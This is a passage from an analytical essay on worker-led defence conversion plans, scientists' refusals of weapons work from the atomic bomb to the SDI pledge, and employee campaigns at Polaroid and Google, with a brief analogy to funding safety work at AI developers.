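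The worker-led Barrow Alternative Employment Committee opposed Trident, the nuclear missile programme on which the yard depended. Schofield became the committee's full-time researcher in June 1985. His main report called for a government-funded centre for marine technology at Barrow, focused on offshore wind and wave power. By 1987, Schofield recalls in *Oceans of Work* (2007), the committee was arguing for marine civil engineering in place of nuclear submarines.

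The peace studies department at Bradford University gave the committee the kind of expert help that the Lucas stewards had wanted and failed to get. The committee also took its case to every union branch at the yard, according to *Barrow Alternatives One Year On*, a 1986 newsletter article by the trade union section of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Many workers remained suspicious of talk about civilian production when the national economy was so weak.

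They had good reason to be, because the government was offering actual jobs. In November 1987 a defence minister told Parliament that the second Trident submarine would employ about 3,000 people at Barrow at its peak (Hansard 1987). The world's first offshore wind farm did not open until 1991, in Denmark. A wind and wave industry at Barrow would have needed public money for years before it had many customers.

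The committee was still right about the danger of depending on Trident. Davies cut the workforce from 14,000 to 10,000 in less than three years, and he expected existing contracts to support about 4,000 jobs by 1997. His own attempt to diversify did little to help. He bought a company that made oil rig equipment, hoping it would bring 200 jobs to Barrow, but then the offshore industry slumped.

West German employees made the most attempts. Röttger (2017), in *Rüstungskonversion und alternative Produktion*, counts more than 40 workplace groups for alternative production by the mid-1980s, many of them at northern shipyards. The groups took the Lucas plan as their model, and the metalworkers' union IG Metall set up an office to advise them on new products. A group usually needed at least two years to work out a proposal. Managers at the aircraft maker VFW/MBB in Bremen refused even to set up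 a joint committee to discuss employees' ideas, and the state-owned shipbuilder HDW was no more willing.

The best-documented group was at Blohm und Voss, a Hamburg shipyard that made frigates for export. Röttger dates the group to autumn 1981 and Voss to 1988, but Voss also describes it taking part in debates in the early 1980s, so the earlier date is more likely. According to Voss, the union's supporters acted because workers at HDW in Kiel had demonstrated for submarine exports to countries including Chile, then a military dictatorship. They wanted to show that other work was available, before their own colleagues made the same demand.

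Only about 20 people took an active part, and many of their colleagues saw the group as a second research department. Its best idea was a network of local heating plants for Hamburg. The yard had made turbines and boilers before, and the city could have been the customer. Managers answered that the markets for the group's products were too small, that the products did not fit the yard's programme, and that they had other plans, but they gave DM15,000 to develop one device, a rotor. By 1989 none of the group's products had gone into production.

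Voss nevertheless credits the group with "qualified pressure" that helped keep employment fairly stable and made managers take diversification more seriously. Outside observers also linked the group to the yard's heavy investment in mechanical engineering. The timing makes this link less likely, since Blohm und Voss had begun to diversify into offshore equipment in the early 1970s, about a decade before the group existed.

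Union pressure had a clearer effect on retraining. In 1988 and 1989 Hamburg ran a DM90 million programme to support its shipyards and workers, and 378 Blohm und Voss employees took training courses in 1988. The city avoided the mass dismissals that people had feared. The government paid for most of this, which made it easy for managers to agree.

Employees at HDW in Hamburg got much further than a proposal. In 1978 HDW's managers wanted to stop building ships in the city and dismiss 1,500 people there. West German law gave employees seats on the company's board, where their representatives and one from the Hamburg government formed a majority. Together they kept the shipbuilding going, limited the cuts to 700 jobs and made the company put more effort into other products. Hamburg agreed to pay more in subsidies.

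By the early 1980s the yard was well regarded by oil companies for its offshore equipment. At the end of 1982 it was expecting a DM70 million order for part of a Norwegian oil rig, and the oil companies wanted HDW to have it. The Norwegian government intervened and gave it to a Norwegian yard. The next year HDW dismissed more than 2,000 of its 4,000 Hamburg workers, who occupied the yard in protest. Voss also blames mistakes by managers, and thinks the 1978 compromise left too much loss-making shipbuilding in place. But even with votes, subsidies and a product that customers wanted, these employees were badly exposed when one large order went elsewhere.

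American employees formed alternative-use committees without waiting for Weiss's bill. In the early 1980s, workers and peace campaigners began looking for civilian work for the General Dynamics shipyard in Quincy, Massachusetts, but the company closed the yard in 1986. At the end of the decade, union members at Unisys, which made military computers in St Paul, Minnesota, asked their colleagues for product ideas but could not get managers to adopt them. Managers could ignore these committees as easily as Lucas had ignored its stewards, because no law backed them.

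### Public workshops in London

The Greater London Council tried to provide some of what the Lucas stewards had lacked. Its enterprise board hired Mike Cooley, the Lucas engineer, as its technology director, and set up five technology networks in the early 1980s. These were workshops, linked to London's polytechnics, that gave residents machine tools and expert help to turn an idea into a prototype. People used them to design products including electric bicycles, small wind turbines and devices for disabled people.

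The networks made it much easier to get from an idea to a prototype. They were less able to find manufacturers and buyers, and they depended heavily on one public body, the Council, for money. After Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the Council in 1986, the networks closed or shrank.

### Florence and Barnoldswick

The longest recent attempt was at a car-parts factory in Campi Bisenzio, near Florence. In July 2021 its owner, GKN, dismissed more than 400 workers by email, and they occupied the plant. Sympathetic researchers helped them draw up a plan for a cooperative to make solar panels and cargo bicycles there. In July 2025, Socialter's *En Italie, les ouvriers de GKN luttent pour la reconversion écologique* described massive public support and said the project had never been so close to success.

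A year later the workers agreed to give up the plant in return for the wages they were owed, and they had a new plan, according to Braun's *Besetzte GKN-Fabrik bei Florenz* (2026). Zazoom's *Gkn finita l'occupazione Una catena al cancello Blindato il concordato* (2026) reports that the occupation ended in October, when the site went back to its current owner, QF. In July, QF had put forward its own proposal to restart industry there. Nove da Firenze's *QF* notes that the planned investment was meant to satisfy the company's creditors.

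Local authorities had already adopted a plan for the site in September, before the occupation ended. Zazoom's *Ex Gkn l'area di Campi Bisenzio ora è di pubblica utilità* (2026) reported it as approved, but according to Met's *Ex GKN, adottato il Piano Regolatore Consortile*, from the Florence area's official news service, the Tuscan regional government still had to give final approval after a period for comments. The plan reserves the land for industry, and the workers may well have helped bring that about by keeping the site in public view through five years of occupation. Feltrin (2026), in *The factory occupation constructing new futures*, argues that the struggle was much more than a labour dispute. The conversion itself has not worked so far, because occupying the building stopped the owner from using it but did not provide the capital to start production.

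A cooperative would also have had to compete with larger manufacturers to sell its solar panels. *The Lucas Aerospace workers' campaign* (Elliott, 1977) had already described this problem at British factories that workers took over in the 1970s. Members of those cooperatives often had to exploit themselves to stay in business.

Workers at Barnoldswick, in Lancashire, won more in much less time. Rolls-Royce announced in 2020 that it would move production of jet-engine fan blades from the town to Singapore, which put about 350 jobs at risk. Members of the union Unite went on strike for nine weeks. In January 2021 the company agreed to keep manufacturing there for ten years with at least 350 employees, and to create a training centre in the town for low-carbon technology.

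This is probably the best result of any of these campaigns, but it's only partly a conversion. The guarantee kept the plant open, and the low-carbon work was a smaller addition. The strikers also had leverage that the threatened workers at Lucas lacked, because their plant still made parts that Rolls-Royce needed. They asked the company to keep a factory going in a business it already knew, which is much easier to agree to than a new product.

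German employees have occasionally won money for new products too. Röttger describes a 2010 agreement at Volkswagen that set up an innovation fund solely to develop new areas of employment. Managers and the works council (the employees' elected representatives) decided together how to spend it. As written, the agreement came closer to reallocation than anything the Lucas stewards got. Röttger adds that this and similar initiatives ended, or at least received less attention, when export orders for the industry's existing products recovered that year.

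### Conversions ordered from above

Fort Detrick was the centre of the US Army's research on biological weapons until President Nixon renounced them in November 1969. In January 1971 Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million for cancer research, and that October he announced that part of Detrick would become a cancer research centre. The National Cancer Institute took over about 70 acres of laboratories and other buildings, and in 1972 it hired a contractor to run them. The centre still operates today as the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research.

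Several things made this easier than converting a factory. Laboratories built to contain dangerous microbes were also suitable for studying viruses that might cause cancer, a fashionable subject at the time. The centre didn't have to sell anything, because one part of the government replaced another as the customer. Nixon had already ended the old work, so nobody at Detrick could put off the change in the hope of new weapons contracts.

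The conversion reused the buildings but came too late for many of the weapons researchers, who had left or lost their jobs by the time the cancer centre opened, more than two years after Nixon's decision. The army kept part of the site for research on defence against biological weapons.

The US programmes of the 1990s were much larger and had mixed results. In 1993 President Clinton announced about $20 billion over five years to help workers, towns and companies adjust to smaller military budgets. One part, the Technology Reinvestment Project, awarded about $470 million in its first competition to companies and universities developing technology with both civilian and military uses. It paid for research but did not guarantee that anyone would buy the results, and Congress ended it within a few years.

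Closed military bases did better. By the mid-2000s, new employers on the sites had replaced most of the roughly 130,000 civilian jobs lost in the closures. *Trident and Jobs* (2015), a Scottish study that argues against replacing Trident, uses American examples to argue that towns can prosper after a large base closes, provided they have early planning, enough money, political will and a say for the workforce. This is weak evidence that a single firm can change its products, because an old airfield can house dozens of unrelated businesses.

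### Did the plan or the money make the difference?

Money without a plan did little good at HDW. The company had about DM500 million at the end of 1976, when it could still have prepared for the decline of shipbuilding. Its managers spent the money on winning ship orders, most of which made a loss. Davies did not think cash was the problem at Barrow either. He could have bought another company at any time, but few of those available would have brought many jobs to the town.

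Plans without money did worse. Between them, employees at Lucas, Barrow and more than 40 German workplaces spent years on research, and the DM15,000 at Blohm und Voss is the only money any of their employers is known to have set aside for one of their products. In the debate on the 1987 West German federal budget, Müller and Suhr's *Entschließungsantrag* proposed moving DM2.4 billion from weapons purchases into a conversion fund, but their party, the Greens, was small and in opposition.

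A customer willing to keep paying for the new work probably mattered most, though there are too few cases to be sure, and they differ in many other ways. Detrick had such a customer, while HDW's offshore business lost the order it was counting on. Germany after 1989 is further evidence that employees' plans did not decide the outcome. When military budgets fell, some arms plants moved to civilian production under arrangements that companies, governments and union leaders negotiated. According to Röttger, nobody consulted the alternative-production groups that still existed.

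Pace gives employees more credit. He found that the best ideas nearly always came from workers and the communities around them, though carrying out those ideas required companies and governments. A good plan can also affect who keeps a job once there is money, as the retraining in Hamburg did.

Staff at an AI developer would not need to find an outside buyer for most safety work, because the company would use the results on its own models. This removes the problem that defeated Davies. The staff would still need funding for the work every year, usually from the same executives who decide how much to spend on training the next model.

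### Recent proposals, and conversion in the other direction

British campaigners still propose defence conversion. In 2024 Khem Rogaly of the think tank Common Wealth published a new Lucas plan covering the country's main weapons sites. He told *The Lucas Plan at 50* that factories retool all the time, and that a government that pays for a site can order it to make something else. He wants public ownership so that shareholders don't take the gains. Schofield objects that keeping the same plants, suppliers and number of jobs would waste public money on a slow and expensive reconstruction.

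In *Arms Industry in the Clyde & Renewable Energy Options*, the Campaign Against Arms Trade makes a more specific proposal for the Clyde, the Scottish river where BAE Systems builds warships. It asks for £200 million of public investment in wave power, which it puts at half the cost of one Type 26 frigate. It expects wave and tidal energy to create several thousand jobs in the area, more than would be lost through lower military spending and tighter arms export controls.

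Supporters of conversion often add that civilian spending creates more jobs than military spending. Pace cites an American study that found $1 billion spent on civilian sectors could produce up to 140 percent more jobs. This argument is more persuasive to a finance minister than to a welder at Barrow, since the new jobs may be in other towns and need other skills. The British government is also not trying to save money on weapons. Schofield notes that it has promised to raise military spending to at least 2.5 percent of national income, while cutting planned extra investment in renewable energy from £25–30 billion to £5 billion.

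In Germany, firms have been moving from civilian work to arms. *Den Betrieb entrüsten* (Schwarzbach, 2025), a handbook for works councils, lists many examples. The tank maker KNDS has taken over a railway works in Görlitz from Alstom. Up to 100 employees of the car-parts maker Continental are due to move from a brake factory to a new Rheinmetall ammunition plant. Trumpf, a laser manufacturer with no history of weapons work, appears to have decided to enter the arms business, and the car-parts maker Schaeffler is also interested.

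These moves suggest that technical difficulty was not the only obstacle to the earlier plans, since firms are finding ways to reuse buildings and staff now that the government has billions to spend on weapons. The comparison isn't quite fair to the earlier managers, because a weapons firm that converts to civilian work loses a customer that tolerates high costs, while a civilian firm that enters the arms trade gains such a customer.

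German unions have changed as well. Delegates sent 24 motions on peace and conversion to IG Metall's 2015 congress, up from three at the previous one, according to LabourNet (2017). Ten years later, Schwarzbach writes, union officials in many places welcomed the expansion of arms factories, and many workers saw weapons work as a lesser evil than unemployment. But when there were rumours that Volkswagen might start making weapons, its works council's spokesman ruled this out, partly on ethical grounds because of the company's history. Under German law the council can propose other products, but it cannot stop managers from choosing weapons.

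## Scientists who refused weapons work

Most employees who drafted conversion plans could do little to a company that rejected their plans. Scientists who refuse weapons work may be able to do more harm to a project, because it needs their knowledge and sometimes their reputation. But refusing alone does not determine where the money goes instead.

### How refusal is meant to work

A new kind of weapon needs specialists, and only a few hundred people may have the right knowledge. If enough of them refuse, the project takes longer or fails. Well-known scientists can also harm a project by refusing, even if it doesn't need their skills, because politicians and the public treat their participation as a sign that the idea is sound. In June 1985, two young physicists at Cornell University began circulating a pledge against President Reagan's missile-defence programme. The pledge relied on both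 effects. According to Physics Today, they wrote that the programme and its "political acceptance" depended crucially on scientists and engineers taking part.

Refusals delay a weapons project only if too few qualified people remain to fill its posts. Suppose a project needs 200 specialists and 1,000 people in the country have the right training. If 600 of them pledge not to work on it, the project can still fill every post from the other 400, perhaps at higher pay. It runs short only when more than 800 refuse, and by then it will probably have started training new people. Even a few refusals can damage the project's reputation, though, and those of a few Nobel laureates may do more damage than those of 600 junior researchers.

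Secrecy makes refusal harder to organise. Scientists on a secret project often don't know what their colleagues think or what the government intends, and those who leave can't explain why. Scientists also have to choose when to refuse. Refusing is easy before a project starts, but at that stage nobody can be sure what it will become. When the weapon is nearly finished, they know what they are objecting to, but their employer needs them less.

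### The atomic bomb, 1944–45

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. When it became clear towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of spying. Their chief admitted that it was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Hardly anybody knew his real reason, so his departure could have no effect as a protest.

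*Rotblat Account* lists the reasons Rotblat's colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some wanted to wait until after the first test before joining any debate, and others until the war with Japan was over. Others thought the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

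Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had worked out how to make plutonium for the bomb, objected later and stayed in their jobs. On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, finished a report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the science secret and that other countries might catch up within about ten years. It warned that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would start an arms race and make it very hard for Americans to persuade anyone to ban a weapon they had just used. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

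They also wrote that if an international ban looked impossible, the government should probably put off even a demonstration, because rivals would then start later and the American lead would grow. An official who cared only about national advantage could have accepted this argument.

Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide told him, falsely, that the secretary of war was out of town. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Four days later Compton and three other senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use"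 (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1945).

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had helped to start the bomb project, then tried a petition to President Truman. He and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed the final version on 17 July. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them.

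*Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Kirstein, 2001) shows that the Franck Report and Szilard's petition both allowed for using the bomb under certain conditions, though officials and historians have often described them as outright opposition. Szilard mainly asked that the United States not use the bomb unless Japan had rejected detailed, public surrender terms. The Allies published terms on 26 July, without mentioning the bomb, and Japan rejected them. A president who thought those terms detailed enough could have granted Szilard's request and still bombed Hiroshima.

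Oppenheimer would not let Szilard's petition circulate at Los Alamos, whose staff were best placed to delay the bomb. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, another project site, 18 scientists signed a version that asked for an explicit warning to Japan, while two others wrote a counter-petition that accused Szilard of endangering security. Kirstein counts 157 names on all the petitions together, out of more than 100,000 people employed by the project.

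General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept the petitions for about a week, then sent them to the secretary of war on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima. Truman never saw them. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the Chicago signers into "important" and "not important" and recorded the circumstances in which some had left the project. Kirstein found no evidence of a purge, but the lists suggest that signing carried some risk.

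It is unclear whether the signers were more or less cautious than most of their colleagues. In a July poll of the Chicago scientists, only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in the most effective military way, and 46 percent preferred a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*. The poll is hard to interpret because, as Kirstein points out, officials often used "military demonstration" as a euphemism for bombing a real target.

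The scientists did not threaten to stop work in either the report or the petition. A strike in Chicago would probably have achieved little, since the laboratory had finished most of its part and the first test took place the day before the final petition. The scientists had more success after the war. Members of Franck's committee helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in 1946 the wider scientists' movement helped persuade Congress to transfer control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission, which continued to make bombs.

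### Göttingen, 1957

Eighteen of West Germany's leading nuclear scientists refused to build a weapon before anyone had asked them to. Several of them advised the government on nuclear research, and the responsible minister, Franz Josef Strauss, had let them see over wine after committee meetings that he wanted West Germany to have its own bomb. In November 1956, soon after Strauss became defence minister, they told him in a private letter that none of them would work on one. At a meeting the following January, he insulted them, threatened them with the treason law, and then said that the government didn't want a national bomb either.

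In April 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were merely a development of artillery and that the West German army needed them. A week later eighteen scientists, including four Nobel laureates, published a declaration. *The Manifesto*, the University of Göttingen's English text of the declaration, states that a single tactical weapon could destroy a small town. The signers urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind and declared that none of the eighteen would help make, test or use such weapons. They also wrote that they wanted to keep working on peaceful nuclear energy.

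Adenauer answered that this was a matter of foreign and military policy and had nothing to do with scientific knowledge. But he faced an election in September, and The Spectator (1957) reported that the declaration had greatly embarrassed his government. Five days after the declaration appeared, he met five of the scientists at the chancellery. In a joint statement, the government confirmed that it would not produce nuclear weapons and therefore had no reason to ask the scientists for help with them.

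The eighteen were satisfied with this, though Adenauer had conceded very little. In 1954 he had already promised West Germany's allies that the country would not make nuclear weapons on its territory. Within weeks of the joint statement, his government secretly agreed to an American plan to equip NATO armies with weapons that could deliver nuclear warheads, while the Americans kept control of the warheads. West German units began training for this in 1958. Adenauer won the election with just over 50 percent of the vote.

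Two years before the Göttingen declaration, some of the same scientists had signed a similar appeal on the island of Mainau, and it had almost no effect. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, attributes the Göttingen declaration's greater effect partly to the coming election and to a conflict with Adenauer that newspapers could easily present as personal. He also argues that, besides acting on conscience, the signers wanted the public to think well of civilian nuclear research, their own field.

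That interest was in tension with the refusal. One of the eighteen, Otto Haxel, had argued in 1952 that every uranium power station inevitably produced nuclear explosive, and that no government would leave the material unused in a crisis. If he was right, the peaceful work they wanted to continue would have given a later government much of what it needed to break Adenauer's promise.

Lorenz still credits the declaration with forcing the government to respond and bringing nuclear weapons into public debate. According to the University of Göttingen, it was also a signal for the mass movement against the weapons that spread across West Germany the following year. The refusal itself probably made a West German bomb a little less likely, because a minister who wanted one would have had to recruit physicists against the public advice of the most famous people in their field. But the promise to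 the allies was a much stronger obstacle, and no government tested the refusal.

### MIT, 1969

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was also a large military contractor. In 1967 it held about $95 million in Defense Department contracts, mostly for two laboratories. One, the Instrumentation Laboratory, had designed the guidance system for a version of the Polaris submarine missile. According to its successor, Draper, the laboratory also designed the guidance computers for the first Moon landing.

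In the autumn of 1968, three physics graduate students began the discussions that led to a one-day research stoppage, according to Inside Higher Ed. Their group, the Science Action Coordinating Committee (SACC), hoped to organise scientists as a counterweight to the military and its contractors. Its targets included a planned missile-defence system and new chemical and biological weapons, according to SACC's founding material. Professors who disliked the idea of a strike formed a separate organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, and persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection on science and society. Bunk describes this as "defanging" the strike.

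On 4 March 1969, MIT researchers could attend the approved talks or stay away from their laboratories in protest, so it is hard to say how many took part in a stoppage. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Ignores Protest at M.I.T* predicted that few Harvard researchers would join. Whatever the turnout, a laboratory can easily make up a day's lost work.

The argument that followed over the laboratories had more effect. That spring a 22-member study group recommended that MIT keep them but shift their work towards domestic and social problems. In October the faculty voted to let the laboratories continue much of their defence work but required them to look for civilian funding, as The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported. This was effectively a conversion plan, but professors and students had pushed for it, and the engineers whose work would have changed had not drafted it.

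MIT's president, Howard Johnson, doubted he could find enough money and said that if he couldn't, the university might have to cut all ties with the laboratories. Charles Stark Draper, the founder of the Instrumentation Laboratory, retired over the new policy. He had no objection to a laboratory for urban problems but, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969), asked, "why tear down what we've already built up?" He expected some researchers to leave for better-paid work if civilian funding was lacking.

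Radicals distrusted the plan too. *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (Sternhell, 1969) reported that they obtained a private memorandum from Draper's successor, Charles Miller, to Johnson and called the conversion "nothing but a fraud". Miller strongly denied this, the article reported. The plan could fail without anyone deceiving the faculty, because the Defense Department was already paying for the missile work and no other agency had offered to pay for a replacement on the same scale. At Fort Detrick, by contrast, the government itself ended the weapons research and then paid for cancer research.

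In 1970 MIT announced that it would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, which it had renamed after Draper. The laboratory became an independent non-profit corporation on 1 July 1973, while MIT kept its other big military laboratory, Lincoln. Draper Laboratory (1998) traces the separation to the conflicts of those years and counts the submarine missile programme among its successes. Wiltshire writes in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that by 1980 nuclear guidance systems dominated Draper Laboratory's priorities and many MIT scholars still had connections with it.

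The protesters probably caused the separation, since MIT had little other reason to give up a laboratory that brought in so much money. But the missile work continued in the same city for the same customer, and MIT's faculty could no longer vote on it.

### The pledge against Star Wars, 1985–86

In 1983 Reagan proposed a defence that would make Soviet nuclear missiles useless, which led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars" to its critics. In the spring of 1985 its officials began recruiting university scientists and quickly received about 3,000 inquiries. SDI official James Ionson told a meeting of university researchers that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to be more generous. MIT's president, Paul Gray, objected that the programme was trying to turn universities into political instruments and,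 according to Physics Today, said that MIT would "not be so used."

Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell, and the physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois, started petitions against taking money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept" SDI funds. In the text published by the American Physical Society, they argued that researchers who took part would lend their institutions' names to a programme of doubtful scientific validity. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. Physics Today reported that, by the organisers' count, the signers included majorities in 59 physics departments.

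Some signers gave up more than others. In The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985), Peter Meyers, an assistant professor of physics, said of military research, "That's where the money is these days." A young physicist in laser research might have given up several years of funding, while many other signers probably had little prospect of an SDI grant and gave up nothing. The 6,500 signatures are therefore better evidence of scientists' opinion than of how much labour the programme lost. Kogut thought few physicists would argue publicly for space-based defences, even if they were interested in working on SDI projects (Physics Today, November 1985).

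David Parnas, a computer scientist who had advised the US Navy for years, was paid $1,000 a day by the SDI office to sit on a panel about the software that would control the SDI missile defence system. He resigned in June 1985 and published a set of short essays explaining why. The software would have to work the first time it was used, in a nuclear war, against weapons and tactics that its programmers could only guess at. Parnas argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust it, because it couldn't be tested under those conditions.

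He had no general objection to military work, so the programme's supporters could not easily dismiss him as a pacifist. But the panel carried on without him and reported in December that the software was feasible if designers chose a simpler, less centralised system.

Congress also kept funding the programme, providing about $1.4 billion for 1985, $2.7 billion for 1986 and more than $3 billion for 1987, though less each year than Reagan had requested. Most of this money went to companies and government laboratories, where the pledge had little reach. Brookhaven, a national laboratory that did not specialise in weapons, had started two SDI projects worth $15.5 million by 1986, according to Physics Today. Scientists and engineers from government and industrial laboratories did express serious concern about SDI in *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), but this was much easier than giving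 up a job.

The campaign very likely helped members of Congress who wanted to cut Reagan's requests, and who also had to consider a large budget deficit and an arms-control treaty that restricted missile defences. A 1987 American Physical Society study further weakened the programme's case by concluding that scientists would need at least another decade of research to judge whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work. Rebecca Slayton's history of the boycott, *Discursive Choices*, describes Reagan's vision as becoming a greatly expanded research programme rather than a working weapon. The pledge contributed little to that outcome, since the technical problems were enormous whoever worked on them.

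Some scientists shared the signers' doubts about SDI but disliked the boycott. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged "extreme caution" in restricting university research and putting pressure on colleagues. Siekevitz, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, replied that political pressure already shaped who got research money. Siekevitz was right about the funding, but that would not have eased the pressure on an untenured physicist who wanted a grant in a department where most of the professors had signed.

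### Does refusal hand the work to less careful people?

The usual objection to refusing is that somebody else will do the work and will probably care less about the consequences. A scientist who stays can notice a dangerous fault, argue for a safeguard or at least tell the people in charge they are making a mistake. If the scientists with the most scruples leave, the project loses the people most likely to do this.

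MIT is the best evidence for the objection. While the university owned the Instrumentation Laboratory, students and professors could press the laboratory to take on civilian work, which was briefly official policy. They lost this influence when the laboratory became independent. If they had accepted slower change and kept it inside the university, they might have shifted some of its work to civilian projects, though only if someone had funded those projects.

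The atomic bomb is weaker evidence, because the objection also assumes that people who stay will have some influence. Franck and his colleagues stayed and wrote a careful report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted it, remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists, because they never got any reaction from Washington. Compton and Oppenheimer had the government's attention and used it to recommend bombing. Rotblat's departure doesn't appear to have delayed the bomb either, so in 1945 leaving was about as ineffective as staying.

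Defenders of refusal reply that delay can be valuable even if replacements finish the job, because in the meantime a government may lose an election, sign a treaty or lose its original reason for wanting the weapon. Germany surrendered in May 1945, about two months before the first atomic test. If the project had run a year late, the war with Japan would probably also have ended without the bomb, although perhaps after an invasion or many more months of blockade and conventional bombing. The reply is reasonable, but none of these movements can show that it delayed a weapon.

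There is better evidence that refusal can reduce a project's legitimacy. Before the pledge began, Ionson told researchers that their participation would help the programme in Congress. He had a reason to flatter them because he was trying to recruit them, but Gray took the claim seriously enough to reject it in public. Critics can also keep using a scientist's reasons for leaving after the scientist has been replaced. The software panel could manage without Parnas, but critics of the programme used his argument for years.

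The effect of a refusal depends heavily on how many other people could do the work. The eighteen Göttingen scientists made up a large share of the people who could have led a West German bomb project in 1957. The 6,500 Americans who signed the SDI pledge were a small share of those who could build sensors, lasers or software, and many of those who didn't sign already worked for military contractors.

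### Refusal and offers of other work

None of these movements got resources reallocated. At most they won some restraint, and in Göttingen and Washington other causes contributed more to that restraint than the scientists' refusal did. The movements did raise public doubt about the weapons, most clearly in the campaigns of 1957 and 1985.

Offering an alternative did not solve the problem, although it changed what officials had to decide. Franck's committee proposed demonstrating the bomb on an uninhabited target, which would have needed no new factory or budget. But the government would have had to give up surprise and use one of its very few bombs, with no assurance that Japan would surrender. The committee also hoped the bomb plants could switch to producing power and radioactive materials after an international ban, which would have required a treaty that did not yet exist.

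West Germany could easily accept the Göttingen scientists' offer because it was already expanding civilian nuclear research and wanted their help. The offer made the scientists look cooperative, which probably helped Adenauer settle with them quickly, but it did not redirect any resources. MIT's faculty asked to change engineers' daily work and could not find the money to do it.

The SDI pledge included no plan for other research. Members of the American Mathematical Society came closer to one in a separate vote. They refused to support SDI and called for a larger share of mathematics funding to be non-military, according to The Scientist's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*. They were asking government agencies and Congress for this, and had little to withhold from either if they refused.

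None of these scientists had a funded alternative behind their refusal, which would have made it a fairer test of conversion plans. Rotblat's move from weapons to other work is the clearest of these cases, but it involved only him. After the war he moved from the physics of the bomb to the medical uses of radiation, and he spent the rest of his academic career at a medical college and hospital.

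## Employee campaigns at technology companies

The scientists who refused weapons work could withhold knowledge that few others had. Most employees of a large technology company are easier to replace, and few have a union or any formal say over contracts. Employees have still changed some companies' decisions since 1970, usually by making an unpopular project do more harm to the rest of the business than the project was worth.

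### Where the pressure comes from

Employees are credible witnesses against their own employer, so a newspaper that would ignore a campaign group will often report that 3,000 engineers object to a contract. The publicity may put off customers and recruits. Suppose a firm hires 2,000 engineers a year and the publicity leads 5 percent of them to go elsewhere. If finding each replacement costs $50,000, the firm loses $5 million a year. A giant company can easily afford that, but the loss could exceed the profit on a small contract.

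American technology companies also pay many employees partly in shares, and shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. In 2018, anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's stock for a year could do so. These votes are usually advisory, and founders often control the result. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, so employees there cannot win a vote without their support.

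### Polaroid and the passbooks, 1970–77

In 1970 two Polaroid employees, the chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams, discovered that South Africa's government was using the company's cameras to take photographs for passbooks, the identity documents that black South Africans had to carry at all times. By Polaroid's own figures, its equipment took 20 percent of the passbook photographs that year.

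*Workers Protest Polaroid's Policy* (Unger, 1970) reports that more than 200 people, most of them workers, rallied near Polaroid's headquarters on 8 October. The organisers demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa, announce this in the United States and South Africa at the same time, and give the profits it had earned in South Africa to African liberation groups, according to Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid*. In a leaflet, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement said that managers had refused to meet its members, and called for a worldwide boycott of Polaroid products.

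Polaroid compromised in January 1971. It stopped selling directly to the South African government, gave money to black education and pressed its local distributor to pay black employees better, but it kept selling through that distributor. The company fired Williams within days of the first protests and Hunter after two and a half months, Hunter told WGBH (2019).

The compromise lasted until November 1977, when a newspaper published evidence that the distributor had been secretly supplying the government. Polaroid then withdrew from South Africa. The leak was the immediate cause, but it would have done much less damage if the employees hadn't already made Polaroid promise in public to stop those sales. Leaving also cost Polaroid fairly little, because South Africa was a very small market for it.

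### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In early 2018 Google employees learned that their company was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. By early April more than 3,000 had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. The letter eventually drew about 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

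The campaign very likely caused that decision. In leaked emails, managers expected the Maven contract, then worth between $9 million and $15 million, to grow to as much as $250 million a year, so they had been planning to expand the work. But the contract they gave up in 2018 was worth only about an hour of Alphabet's revenue. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

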